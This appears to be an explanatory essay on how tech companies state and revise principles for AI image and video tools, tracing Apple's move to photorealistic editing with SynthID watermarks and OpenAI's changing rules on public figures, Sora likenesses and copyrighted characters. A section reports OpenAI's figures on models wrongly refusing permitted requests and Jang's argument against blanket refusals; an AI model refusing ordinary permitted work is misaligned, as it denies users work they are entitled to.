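# Company principles on AI-generated content: what firms say, what they launch, and how to check

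## What counts as a stated principle, and what counts as a change in it?

A stated principle is a company's public statement of what its generative features will and will not do, together with any reason the company gives. For example, a company may say it refuses to make lifelike fakes, or promise to label every image its model produces. A generative feature is a product function that uses an AI model to create or alter text, images, sound or video, such as making a picture from a typed description or changing the background, clothes or face in an uploaded photograph. Phones, search engines, chatbots and social networks now include such features, and the companies behind them often state principles for them.

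Many of these statements respond to deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings of real people doing or saying things they did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fraud, blackmail, bullying and defamation among their uses, and cites a study in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) argues that the damage came mostly from voice-clone fraud and from sexual images that people made of classmates and acquaintances. Researchers and officials had expected the worst damage in elections, but no documented case shows a deepfake video deciding any of the big national votes of 2024. The most-cited candidate for a fake that swayed an election is an audio recording released just before Slovakia voted in September 2023.

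A non-consensual sexualised image is one altered or generated to show a real person sexually without their agreement. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. UNICEF estimated in *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) that at least 1.2 million children across 11 countries had sexual deepfakes made of them in one year. It modelled that estimate from household surveys of about 1,000 children per country. Both figures depend on what people were willing to tell an interviewer, so the true scale is uncertain.

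Companies respond to these worries with safeguards, meaning filters, age checks, labels and any other measure meant to prevent or reduce harm. Two of these safeguards need definitions first.

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself that software can detect. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which one program adds the signal to a finished image and a matching program checks for it. Because the signal is in the picture rather than the file's metadata, it can survive everyday changes such as compression, though a determined attacker may still remove it.

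Provenance metadata is information attached to a file about its origin and edits. The main industry standard for signing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature reveals tampering with the metadata, but adding the metadata is optional, anyone can remove it, and it cannot show that a picture is true.

### Seven forms of statement

The same sentence carries different weight depending on where a company puts it. The table runs roughly from the weakest form to the strongest.

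| Form | Who can change it | Does a change leave a trace? | Can an outsider test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's remark in an interview | The executive, or any later spokesperson | Only in the press | Rarely; remarks tend to express an attitude |
| Press release | The company | The old page may stay online, with nothing to link it to the new position | Where it names a specific function |
| Usage policy | The company | Sometimes, through dates, changelogs and old versions | In part: the text is public, the enforcement mostly is not |
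| Published specification of model behaviour | The company, after internal review | Yes, if the company keeps dated versions online | Yes, by prompting the model |
| Product limit | The company, through a software update | Often none except the new behaviour | Yes, by using the feature |
| Joint pledge | The signatories and whoever convened them | The text stays public; a signatory's neglect of it may not show | Only where the wording is concrete and companies disclose what they did |
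| Legal duty | Legislators, regulators, courts | Yes, in the public record | In part; regulators can demand evidence that the public cannot |

Interview remarks rank lowest because nobody has to approve a departure from them. But executives often give reasons in interviews that formal documents leave out. Apple's comments on AI-altered photographs, which the next section covers, include such remarks.

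A usage policy is a company's written rules on what users may make with its tools. Companies differ widely in how much they record changes to these rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, link to the previous version and include a changelog going back to February 2021, which is an unusually full record. Among the romantic chatbot platforms examined in *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), only Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, gave access to earlier terms. Those terms let xAI notify its global users of a change just by updating the date at the top of the page. The survey *Decoding the Digital Fine Print* (2024) found that 22 of 86 generative AI companies had no terms of service and that 17 of the other 64 had undated terms. Without a date or a saved copy, an outsider cannot show that a policy has changed.

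A changelog may not show which rules changed. OpenAI summarized its January 2024 revision as an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", so readers have to compare the two texts to find the changes. New wording may also leave the product unchanged. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that some lawyers celebrated OpenAI's October 2025 revision as a ban on legal advice, while ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for anyone who asked.

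The best-known published specification is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change and a group drawn from several departments approves it. The company puts dated versions online, so readers can compare the texts, which they couldn't do with an interview. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the 29 October 2026 version. Within a week, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, had compared the old and new texts and judged them similar in philosophy and practice, despite many line edits.

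It is hard to hold a company to a specification. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as partly a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what its models do, so a model that departs from the text may not have been updated to match it yet. OpenAI also says the Spec covers only the model, while the whole product includes monitoring and policy enforcement. Outsiders can start with the test scenarios that OpenAI publishes alongside the text.

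A product limit is a restriction built into the feature, such as allowing only cartoon styles. While it is in place, it is stronger than any document because it works even if users haven't agreed to it or don't know about it. But an update can remove it overnight, and the only evidence may be that the feature now allows something it used to block. Nobody can show that change unless someone tried the feature before the update. Trying it can also be risky, because OpenAI forbids both "unsolicited safety testing" and bypassing its safeguards, and users who break its rules can lose access.

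Joint pledges are less firm than they look. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and 16 companies had signed by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the pledges had no penalties or monitoring mechanism. The text also gave no criteria for judging compliance, so the researchers broke it into 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the companies. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13%. A zero on an indicator meant that the researchers had not found sufficient public evidence from the company, not that they had caught it breaking its word, so most readers cannot tell whether it complied.

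A legal duty is the only form that someone other than the company can enforce, but it is not permanent. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed mandatory requirements, and President Trump rescinded it. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments of the same year were never undone. The order of the table is therefore a rule of thumb.

### How to read a statement

A hypothetical company might announce, "Our app will not make realistic images of people." The subject, scope, reason and qualifiers of such a sentence all need attention.

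The subject is "our app". The company may sell the underlying model to other developers, and the sentence does not cover their apps. The scope depends on three words. "Make" may or may not include altering a photograph that the user uploads. "Realistic" probably means looking like a photograph, but it could arguably include a very lifelike oil painting. "People" could mean real, identifiable people or any human face. The company has given no reason, so nobody will be able to say later whether the reason still holds. The sentence also has no qualifiers, which are words that limit a statement's reach. If the company had added "in the first version", it would have promised almost nothing beyond launch day.

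OpenAI prohibits the use of a person's likeness without their consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This clause restricts users but doesn't promise that the model will refuse. It applies only if the person hasn't consented and the use could confuse authenticity, so an obvious caricature of someone who never agreed to it seems to fall outside the clause, although other clauses, on harassment or intimate content, might still cover it. In its summary of the Model Spec, OpenAI also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will "never" use its hidden instructions to the model to intentionally compromise objectivity. "Never" rules out exceptions at any time, but "intentionally" weakens the promise considerably, because an outsider can see that an answer is slanted but not whether the company intended it.

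Changing which models a principle covers can matter more than changing what it requires. Wang and colleagues record that the July 2023 White House pledges covered only models more powerful than the industry's current frontier, which the pledges defined by naming GPT-4 and, for images, DALL-E 2. In September 2023 the White House kept the commitments the same but changed the measure to each company's own most advanced model. This made little difference for a company at the frontier. For a company well behind it, the July wording would have covered nothing until the company surpassed the whole industry, while the September wording covered its next flagship model.

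### Six outcomes

When the invented app reaches the public, its maker may have honoured the sentence, gone beyond it, or departed from it in one of four ways. That gives six outcomes:

- *Kept.* The feature does what the company said, within the scope it stated. Every request for a picture of a person produces a cartoon.
- *Withdrawn.* The company openly drops the principle and offers nothing in its place. The app launches with a photographic portrait mode as a selling point.
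- *Narrowed.* The principle survives over a smaller area. The app refuses realistic images of real people, and produces invented faces freely.
- *Replaced by another safeguard.* The company drops one protection and offers a different one. Realistic portraits of anyone are available, and each carries an invisible watermark.
- *Kept on paper but not in practice.* The statement stands and the product departs from it. The company still repeats its sentence, but a user who uploads a snapshot and asks for a small edit gets a lifelike new picture of the person in it.
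- *Tightened.* The company extends the principle or adds to it. The app refuses cartoons of real people as well.

These are working distinctions for sorting cases, and a single launch can fall under two of them. For example, a company might narrow its written rule for an app and then fail to apply even the narrower rule.

Replacement needs the most care, because calling a change a replacement does not establish that the new protection is as good as the old. For example, OpenAI's changelog records that in November 2022 the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would instead monitor for violations by automated and manual means. This replaced a check before the fact with one after it. Whether users were worse off depends on how well the monitoring worked, which the changelog cannot show. A change in April 2025 was more contested. OpenAI downgraded persuasion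 and deception in the framework it uses to assess dangerous capabilities and left such risks largely to its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought it reasonable, partly because the risk is hard to measure before release.

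For the invented app, the answer depends on who needs protecting. A watermark may help a viewer who wonders whether a picture is real, but it doesn't protect a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake nude that they all know is fake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that some content does harm even when everyone recognises it as synthetic.

A company can change a principle without breaching it. Some statements include an end point. The White House signatories agreed to follow their commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force, so a company that stopped then would have done what it said. Other statements depend on facts that can change. The Model Spec once advised models to show their working before answering hard calculations, but OpenAI explains that newer models learn to do this in training, which makes the advice largely unnecessary. OpenAI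 also gives two opposite reasons for revising its usage policies, to avoid being overly restrictive and to protect users better, and either can be honest.

The reason for a rule therefore matters as much as the rule. If the invented company had refused to generate realistic images of people because it feared fake videos would decide elections, Raza's findings would give it some grounds to reconsider. If it had refused because people use such tools to make fake nude images of their classmates, the evidence since then would firmly support keeping the rule. Outsiders can make that comparison when the company records its reason from the start. A reason first given on the day the rule changes deserves more suspicion, because the company chose it knowing what it had to justify.

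## How did Apple's position on AI-altered photographs change between 2024 and 2026?

In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs. It included Image Playground, an app that makes pictures from typed descriptions, and Clean Up, a tool in the Photos app that erases things from photographs. Both did less than rival products, and Apple's executives said from the start that this was deliberate and explained why. In 2026 Apple lifted many of the limits, and its critics think it also gave up the principle behind them.

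### 2024: drawn pictures and a water bottle

The first Image Playground offered three styles, animation, illustration and sketch, according to PetaPixel's *Apple’s All-New Image Playground Promises More Than Cartoons* (2026). John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, explained why it had no photographic style: "You don't want to make it easy to make deepfakes," according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks*. On photorealistic images, he said "there's no reason to do that in the first version", since people who wanted them had many other tools. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, gave another reason: "We want to create no confusion on these points."

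The two executives made different commitments for Apple. Giannandrea's concerned what users might make and applied only to the first version, while Federighi's concerned what viewers would believe and had no time limit.

Apple released Clean Up on 28 October 2024 with iOS 18.1, an iPhone software update. Shortly before, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal interviewed Federighi, showed the tool erasing a water bottle from a photograph, and asked why Apple stopped there when Google's and Samsung's phones could generate whole new parts of a picture. TechSpot quotes him as saying there were "lots of debates internally" even about removing the bottle, because it "was there when you took the photo". He said demand for such a tool was very high, and Apple was willing to take the "small step" of letting people remove details that don't "fundamentally change the meaning of what happened".

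He then said that people treat photographs as evidence of reality and that Apple's phones are in constant use, so "it's important to us that we help purvey accurate information, not fantasy". PetaPixel's *Apple Wants to Keep Smartphone Photos True to Real Life* quotes him more fully. He also said that Image Playground's model was capable of photorealism, but Apple had chosen to avoid it because, as TechSpot quotes him, "we never wanted someone to have any confusion" about whether Stern was really wearing a fuzzy hat.

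Federighi also described AI as a "decades-long arc" and said Apple would "do it responsibly", according to MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Explains Phased Release of Apple Intelligence Features* (2024). He committed Apple to a general approach without ruling out any particular feature.

His test for photo editing was whether an edit changes the meaning of the scene. The tool could apply only a rough version of that test, removing things but not adding them, because only the user knows whether a man in the background was a stranger or an uncle. From launch, Clean Up could erase people, which can change the meaning of a photograph as much as adding them.

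Apple labelled pictures edited with Clean Up, though not very visibly. The Photos app showed "Modified with Clean Up" beside an edited picture, and the file's metadata carried a similar credit. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 18 marks up AI edits with “Apple Photos Clean Up” label* pointed out that recipients had to save the picture to their own Photos app or use special software to see the label. Federighi said Apple would also mark the metadata of Image Playground pictures, though viewers could already tell from the cartoon styles that these were not photographs.

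Earlier that year, in February 2024, Samsung had taken a very different position. It responded to criticism of the AI editing on its Galaxy S24 phone by saying that there is no such thing as a real picture, according to TechSpot. By that reasoning, no edit can make a picture less real, so Samsung had set no standard that its later products could fail. People could accuse Apple of a reversal two years later because it had set such a standard.

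### June 2026: photorealism, with limits in one app

Apple added little to its photo editing for a year and a half. In late April 2026, Clean Up was still the only AI editing feature it had released for Photos, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 to Add New Apple Intelligence Photo Editing Tools* (2026). On 8 June 2026, Apple announced a new generation of Apple Intelligence at its annual developer conference, running on models it had built with Google.

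Image Playground changed most. Apple (2026) announced in a press release that the app could create images "in virtually any style, now including photorealistic", and called this "a major transformation". Users could also start from a real photograph and type the change they wanted, or circle an object to move or resize it. In the keynote, Apple turned a real photograph of a woman into a picture of her holding a birthday cake. Jess Weatherbed of The Verge noticed that the app had also replaced the background and her outfit, although the request mentioned only the cake. Weatherbed (2026) used this demonstration to criticize Apple in *Apple is embracing the fantasy of AI photo editing*.

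The Photos app gained two tools and a stronger version of an old one:

- *Extend* widens the frame and fills the new space with generated scenery, for example after the user straightens a crooked horizon.
- *Spatial Reframing* shifts the viewpoint, as though the photographer had stood somewhere else, and generates whatever the original camera could not see.
- *Clean Up* removes larger and more complicated things and fills the hole more convincingly.

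Apple promised to embed SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in pictures that Image Playground generates and in photographs that people edit with its AI tools.

Jon McCormack, who runs camera and photos software at Apple, said in the WIRED interview *Apple's Camera Chief Thinks AI Can Give You Superpowers* that "a photograph is of something that actually happened," and described the limits on Apple's AI photo tools. The tools generate only background and do not change the main subject's face. Clean Up does not remove the main subject. Extend enlarges a picture by 25% and works only once, so users cannot save the result and extend it again.

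In another interview, he told Tyler Stalman that Apple chose 25% because people want to loosen a tight crop or level a horizon, and its testing suggested that was enough for either. It is unclear what the 25% measures. McCormack said Extend makes the frame 25% bigger, while 9to5Mac's *Apple explains the goal of iOS 27’s new AI features in Photos* reported the limit as 25% on each side. If the picture's area grows by 25%, a fifth of the finished image is AI-generated. If each edge moves out by 25% of the picture's width or height, the finished image has 2.25 times the original area, and about 56% of it is AI-generated. Anyone with the feature can check by measuring how much of the new frame the old picture fills.

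The rule about the main subject does not protect anyone else in the photograph. A columnist for Amateur Photographer objected that Apple's demonstration erased two entire people, which was "rather different from nuking the odd blemish". That is a fair objection to Federighi's idea of a small step, but it also applies to the 2024 version, which removed people too, though less well than the 2026 version.

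A bigger problem is that these limits apply only to Photos. Image Playground, a separate app on the same phone, can edit a photograph of a friend to "add a hat or an accessory that looks real", according to MacRumors' *What's New in the iOS 27 Photos App*. In 2024, Federighi used almost exactly this example to explain what Apple did not want.

### What reached users in autumn 2026

The Photos tools arrived with iOS 27 in September, and Apple had announced the new Image Playground for the same release. The watermark came later, in iOS 27.2. *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* (Chawake, 2026) reported its arrival on 27 October, and *iOS 27.2 just upgraded Apple Photos in two ways, here’s what’s new* (Christoffel, 2026) also places the update in that week. Earlier in October, Google was still promising that its detector would work on Apple's models "soon", according to the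 headline of *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026).

So for at least three weeks, iPhone owners could add invented scenery to their photographs without the watermark that Apple had announced alongside the tools. McCormack had told WIRED that SynthID would come "later this year", so readers might have expected a gap. But Apple promised in its press release that edited photographs would include the watermark automatically, and did not mention a delay.

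Apple set out the details in a support document on 5 November, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised. The watermark covers Image Playground, Image Wand (which turns sketches into pictures), Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing. Editing an ordinary photograph with one of those tools also adds the watermark. IT之家's *肉眼不可见* (2026) explains that users can check a picture by uploading it to synthid.com. WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) adds that the iPhone has no function for reading the watermark.

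McCormack had promised in June that "anything that is generative coming out of Apple" would carry SynthID, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). The support document's list is narrower, but it includes the tools that can produce or alter images that look like photographs.

The most expert review so far is *Casting an expert eye on Apple’s AI photo-retouching features*, which Joe Rosensteel, a visual effects artist, published in Six Colors in November. Rosensteel's complaint is that Apple hides what the tools do. They can cap the resolution, shift colours, blur the boundary of the edited area and filter pixels that the user meant to keep. A button shows the unedited photograph, but the damage may be too small to see on a phone screen. The interface also doesn't mention the watermark, so people cannot decide whether a small repair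 is worth having their photograph marked as AI. The watermark doesn't record which edits someone made. Rosensteel has no objection to people editing their photographs and doesn't think family pictures should have to meet the standard of courtroom evidence.

These findings complicate Apple's statement that Spatial Reframing would "only generate new content where the perspective has been shifted". Readers would probably assume that the rest of the picture stays the same, but a tool can alter it without generating new content, so the statement may be literally true.

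Apple added an age recommendation to Image Playground. "The recommended age for Realistic Images is 18+," according to Apple's *Create original images with Image Playground on Mac*, and parents can block image creation in the Screen Time settings. The same guide explains how to put up to three people from a photo library into a picture, change the background or "add something entirely new". A recommendation is much weaker than an age check, and a parental block works only if a parent sets one. The cartoon styles protected students from realistic fakes made by classmates without anyone having to change a setting.

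Apple also shipped a camera mode that fits Federighi's concern for accurate information better than any of the editing tools. Reference Image, announced on 9 September 2026 for the iPhone 18 Pro, lets a photographer prove that a picture is a real capture (Mayo, 2026, *iPhone 18 Pro can authenticate that your photo wasn't edited with AI*). The camera sensor cryptographically signs the pixel data right after capture, before the phone's operating system can touch it. Apple's servers then turn the signed data into a viewable picture that Apple itself cannot see. The phone also fetches a secure timestamp every 15 minutes on average and another after the shot, so the system can guarantee that the photographer took the picture between the two.

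In *Apple Reference Image* (2026), Apple's engineers conceded that modern cameras depend on heavy image processing, which makes Samsung's remark plausible. But they concluded that the processing needs to be open to public verification, whereas Samsung had concluded that no picture is real. They also wrote that a picture's photorealistic appearance is "no longer sufficient to establish its veracity", and they blamed this on widely available AI tools, although Apple was about to ship one itself.

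Reference Image protects few photographs so far. It works only on the main camera of the two iPhone 18 Pro models, the photographer has to switch it on beforehand, and iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) reports launch restrictions in China and the EU. In 2024 Apple tried to keep all iPhone photographs fairly trustworthy by limiting how their owners could alter them, whereas Reference Image gives much stronger proof for a smaller set of photographs.

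### The 2024 position, claim by claim

Apple's executives made several separate claims in 2024, and they fared differently.

| Claim in 2024 | Situation in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Apple will not make deepfakes easy "in the first version" (Giannandrea) | Photorealism arrived two years later, with a new generation of the software | Kept, and then expired |
| Image Playground makes nothing photorealistic (Federighi) | It makes photorealistic pictures, including of people the user knows | Replaced by another safeguard: the watermark, plus an age recommendation |
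| Nobody should be confused about whether a pictured event happened (Federighi) | A viewer often cannot tell by looking | Kept on paper but not in practice |
| Editing in Photos removes minor details and leaves the meaning alone (Federighi) | Photos also invents scenery and shifts the viewpoint; the main subject stays off limits | Narrowed |
| Apple marks AI edits and AI images as such | The mark is now in the pixels as well as the metadata tradition Apple began with, but it arrived late and the interface doesn't mention it | Tightened, after a delay |
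| People should be able to rely on photographs (Federighi) | Strong proof for those who use Reference Image, and more ways to alter everything else | Tightened for a few pictures, narrowed for the rest |

The third row is the most debatable. Apple has not retracted Federighi's statement, and it would presumably say that the watermark prevents confusion. Whether Apple has reversed its position depends mostly on whether that is right.

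### A reversal, or the same aim by other means?

Weatherbed thinks Apple reversed its position. The company once asked whether generative editing was worth the risk of distorting people's view of the world, but Weatherbed writes that "now it seems Apple no longer believes that photos should accurately capture reality". Weatherbed's best guess is that Apple changed its mind because of the SynthID watermark, and the article describes the company as "betting it all" on that technology.

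Apple has not directly explained how its position changed. Its June press release does not mention deepfakes or explain why the concerns of 2024 had eased. Any case that Apple's aim has stayed the same has to rest on what its staff said about the Photos tools and on the watermark. McCormack said that Apple's tools should keep "the sanctity of that moment", and told Stalman that in the edited examples "there was nothing that became fake". PetaPixel wrote that Apple's commitment to transparency about AI content had not changed.

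Giannandrea's qualifier, "in the first version", supports Apple's case, because Apple waited two years before allowing photorealism. Weatherbed quotes Federighi at length but leaves out Giannandrea, which makes the 2024 position look firmer than it was. But the qualifier doesn't explain what changed. If the worry was that people would make deepfakes, the harm from sexual images of classmates and acquaintances gave Apple no reason to relax by 2026. Apple could argue that other tools were by then so common that its own restraint prevented little. But Giannandrea had already cited those tools in 2024 as a reason for Apple to stay out.

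Apple would find it harder to avoid contradicting Federighi's "never." He said that Apple never wanted anyone to be confused about what was real, and that it had kept Image Playground unrealistic for that reason. He did not say that Apple would never make photorealistic images. On this reading, Apple could allow them without contradicting him if something else prevented the confusion.

The watermark is harder to strip than Apple's 2024 metadata label, but it is clearly weaker than the cartoon styles, at least for the purpose Federighi described, and it was missing for the first weeks of iOS 27. If someone uses Apple's tools to make a picture of Stern in the fuzzy hat and sends it to a group chat, everyone there now sees what looks like a photograph, where in 2024 they would have seen a cartoon. To learn that the picture isn't real, one of them has to suspect it, know that synthid.com exists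 and upload the picture there. Social networks may eventually label such pictures automatically, which would help a good deal, but Weatherbed describes those efforts as early.

iDrop News' *Image Playground Grows Up with Photorealistic AI in iOS 27* suggests a less flattering explanation for the whole sequence. Avoiding a deepfake controversy may have been part of Apple's motive in 2024, but its models "likely weren't ready for that kind of heavy lifting either". Federighi had denied this in advance when he said that the model was capable of photorealism. The later history gives the suspicion some support: when photorealism came, it needed a new model running on Apple's servers, and Apple has to ration it with daily limits. The two accounts are compatible, since a model may be able to produce photorealistic pictures without producing good ones. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because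 they could only use the 2024 model through an app that restricted its styles. But if poor quality did play a part, Apple gave up less in 2024 than Federighi made it sound, and the principle had not yet met a real test.

"Reversal" fairly describes the change in Apple's reason for limiting Image Playground, although the company had never promised to keep the limit for good. The word is too strong for Photos. McCormack's definition of a photograph in June 2026 is close to the older Apple phrase that Weatherbed holds against the company, "a personal celebration of something that really, actually happened", and the tools still protect the main subject. Reference Image, which Apple announced three months after Weatherbed wrote, is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the company had stopped caring whether photographs are accurate. Allison Johnson, who tried the Photos tools for The Verge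 that June, found them "pretty tame" next to those on Google's Pixel phones. Johnson (2026), in *Apple’s new AI photo editing tools mostly work, for better and worse*, was still uneasy, because the iPhone is the most popular camera in the world and its owners were getting serious AI editing for the first time.

The limits in Photos could loosen further. Weatherbed thinks Apple may build more ambitious editing features if it decides that SynthID is enough to stop people being misled. McCormack says Apple chose the number in its 25% rule by studying what people need when they fix a crop or a horizon. Apple could therefore raise the number if people turned out to need more. In 2024, Federighi had justified Clean Up partly by how many people wanted it.

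## How have OpenAI and Google rewritten their rules for generated images and video?

Apple set one strict limit and lifted it two years later. OpenAI and Google also started cautiously, in 2022, but have changed their rules many times since, sometimes within days of a launch, and have tightened them about as often as they have loosened them.

### OpenAI's ban on public figures, and the opt-out list that replaced it

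In 2022 OpenAI did not let users of its image generator, DALL-E, make pictures of celebrities or politicians. It aimed to prevent disinformation, according to IAPP's *AI text-to-image generator tech outpacing ability to shape 'norms' for its use* (2022). For some months it also stopped people from uploading and editing photographs of faces, a limit it lifted in September 2022. It told users that its filters had improved and that people had asked to change the backgrounds of family photographs. One surgeon wanted to use the tool to show patients how they might look after an operation.

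The ban on public figures lasted until 25 March 2025, when OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. OpenAI described the new rules in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). A system card is a developer's account of a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI said the DALL-E models had used technical measures "intended to prevent any images of a public figure". The new generator would depict adult public figures unless they asked OpenAI not to allow it. OpenAI would still try to block lifelike pictures of public figures who were minors, and erotic, hateful or violent material that broke its policies. It said the change made room for educational, historical, satirical and political uses.

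Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the change at greater length in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). Jang explained that OpenAI was giving up blanket refusals on sensitive subjects and would try to refuse only what could do real harm. Jang argued that staff at an AI company are poor judges of what people should be allowed to create, and that they notice the harm a tool might do more readily than the jokes and ideas lost when it refuses. The essay's best evidence is that the model used to refuse ordinary requests to make someone's eyes look more Asian or to make someone heavier. Jang wrote that these refusals had implied that those features were offensive in themselves.

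OpenAI applied the same reasoning to the opt-out list. It did not want to decide who was important enough to deserve protection, so it let people decide for themselves. Jang said the list was open to "anyone who can be depicted by our models", whereas the system card described it as an option for public figures. A private person whom the model does not know by name gains nothing from the list, because the risk to them comes from somebody uploading their photograph. Public figures could use the list only if they knew it existed, and UTS (2025), an Australian university, observed a few weeks later that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could.

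OpenAI tightened other rules on the same day. It began refusing requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, and it barred users from editing uploaded photographs of children. To enforce the second rule, it built a classifier that sorts uploads into adults, children and pictures with no lifelike person, and tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on close to 4,000 images, the classifier identified 97% of the photographs of children. One in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else, so some young-looking adults would have been unable to edit their own portraits.

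### What the refusals cost

OpenAI published figures relevant to Jang's argument. They compare two set-ups on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around the rules. The lighter set-up checked prompts and finished images. The heavier one also let the chat model refuse a request before any image was made.

| Share of cases | Lighter set-up | Heavier set-up |
|---|---|---|
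| Output broke OpenAI's rules | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| Refused a request that the rules allowed | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| The same, for violent, abusive or hateful imagery | 8.3% | 20.5% |

The extra layer stopped about a third of the remaining violations but more than doubled the wrongful refusals. It refused a fifth of the acceptable requests on violent and hateful subjects, which satire and history lessons often cover. That supports Jang's view, but the testers deliberately used borderline prompts. On prompts that reflected everyday use, the system refused fewer than 1% of acceptable requests with or without the extra layer.

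These figures also can't measure what was lost under the old ban, because OpenAI counts a refusal as wrongful only if the request complies with the rules in force at the time. Under the DALL-E rules, blocking a cartoon of a president would have counted as a success. OpenAI has not published how many people asked for such satire, so outsiders can't tell how much of it the ban suppressed.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI may also have been under pressure from rivals such as xAI, which restricted images less. Jang does not mention competitors in the essay, but anticipates that readers will accuse OpenAI of lowering its standards, and replies that this would be unfair to the team's research and debate.

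### Sora 2: three rules for three kinds of likeness

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025, along with an invitation-only social app for sharing the results. For living people, it returned to a stricter rule than the one it used for still images. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the app would not make videos of public figures from a text prompt, and would block other real people unless they had agreed through a feature called cameo, in which users recorded themselves and chose who could use the recording. OpenAI also restricted uploads of photographs showing lifelike people. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), it said its policies were stricter than those for image generation because Sora was more realistic and added motion and audio.

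Within six months, OpenAI allowed still images of politicians unless they objected and banned videos of them unless they consented. The two rules are consistent if the reason for the difference is video's greater realism. But they show that OpenAI considered a broad ban reasonable when it thought the risk was high enough.

Despite the ban, users of the early release generated the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness without his consent. On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces. According to the statement, OpenAI had required consent from the start and regretted the "unintentional generations". The statement also said OpenAI had since strengthened its guardrails, though the written rule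 stayed the same.

Before launch, OpenAI generated videos from thousands of hostile prompts, using a version of the model that did not refuse, and measured how many its filters caught. The filters caught 98.4% of sexual content that used somebody's likeness. But the published results have no category for real people shown without their consent in otherwise harmless scenes, so readers could not have foreseen this problem from them. Preventing such videos was a large part of the consent rule's purpose.

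OpenAI treated dead public figures differently from living ones, letting users make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, as NPR reported in Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). OpenAI had promised in its system card to block "public figures", with no exception for the dead. Within three weeks, fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and fleeing the police had spread widely on social media. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her videos of her father.

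On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would block videos of King. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but concluded that families should have the final say. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* adds that other estates could also ask OpenAI to stop using a likeness. The new rule for the dead was therefore an opt-out, similar to the one living public figures had for still images.

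*Forgiveness Before Permission*, a comment in a University of Miami law review, objects that this approach leaves individuals and estates to search the internet for misuse and then ask for its removal. The objection is strong for families without lawyers. But when OpenAI blocked King altogether, it stopped the shoplifting videos and presumably also historical uses such as classroom re-enactments of his speeches, the sort of blanket refusal Jang had argued against.

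OpenAI moved fastest on copyrighted characters. Before the launch, it told studios and talent agencies that Sora might use their characters unless they opted out. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI would not accept a single opt-out request covering all of a studio's works and expected owners to report the violations they found. OpenAI had previously criticised opt-out schemes.

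A few days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in *Sora update #1* to give rights holders "more granular control" over how Sora used their characters, similar to the consent rule for living people. He presented this as a response to owners who were excited about "interactive fan fiction" but wanted to set terms for the use of their characters or refuse it. He also planned to share revenue with them. Altman set no date and warned that some "edge cases" would get through, so the promise was weaker than a ban on unlicensed characters.

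Altman wrote that OpenAI had discussed the question at length before the launch. OpenAI seems to have learned little in those few days that studios could not have told it beforehand. The talent agencies were not satisfied. MPR News (2025) quotes United Talent Agency insisting, more than two weeks after the launch, on consent, credit and compensation for its clients.

### The last rewrite and the closure

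Much of *Creating with Sora safely*, OpenAI's account of Sora's protections published on 23 March 2026, repeats the September 2025 launch post word for word. But where OpenAI had first written that "all outputs" carried a visible watermark, it now wrote "many outputs". The original sentence began with "At launch", so OpenAI had not broken its commitment, but someone who remembered only the rest of the sentence would have expected every video to be marked.

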